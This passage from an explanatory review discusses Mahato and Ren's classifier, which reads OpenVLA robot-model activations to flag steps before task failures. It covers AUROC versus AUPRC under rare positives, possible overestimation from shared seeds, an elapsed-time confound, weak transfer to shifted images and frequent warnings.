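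Within failed attempts, the classifier detected the last 15 steps before the logged failure with an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the actions varied when the image shifted slightly scored 0.496, no better than chance. But the classifier's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was only 0.352. AUPRC averages precision, the share of alarms that are correct, as the alarm threshold is lowered to catch more of the pre-failure steps.

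The two scores differ so much because the steps just before a failure are rare. Suppose 300 of 10,000 steps are in the warning window, and a threshold catches 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. This gives 240 correct alarms and 485 false ones, a precision of 33 per cent. If half of the steps were in the window, the same rates would give 4,000 correct alarms and 250 false ones, a precision of 94 per cent. AUROC depends only on the two rates, so it is the same in both cases. A random ranking would have an AUPRC equal to the share of steps in the window, which is 0.03 in the first case. An AUPRC of 0.352 is therefore far better than chance but would still mean many false alarms.

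Even the 0.972 is probably too high for new attempts. The fitting and test data came from separate runs, but those runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Mahato and Ren therefore claim only that the activations separate these steps in hindsight.

The classifier could be relying on elapsed time here too. When no wrong grasp, drop or stall was detected in a failed attempt, the timeout was logged as the failure. The classifier then had to identify the last steps before a fixed limit, and any cue to elapsed time would help it do so. Mahato and Ren do not report how many failures were labeled this way, and they did not compare the classifier with a step counter.

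On shifted camera images, without refitting, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.689 and its AUPRC to 0.062. The classifier had learned more than how to detect a black rectangle, but most of its accuracy did not carry over to a different disturbance. The robot succeeded in all 100 attempts with changed colours, so those attempts could not test whether the classifier detects failure.

The classifier would also often interrupt normal work. Mahato and Ren counted an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode in runs with undisturbed images, with the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from those same runs. Some of these warnings may have been correct, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 attempts even with an unobstructed view. Counting only the warnings in successful attempts would give the actual false-alarm rate.
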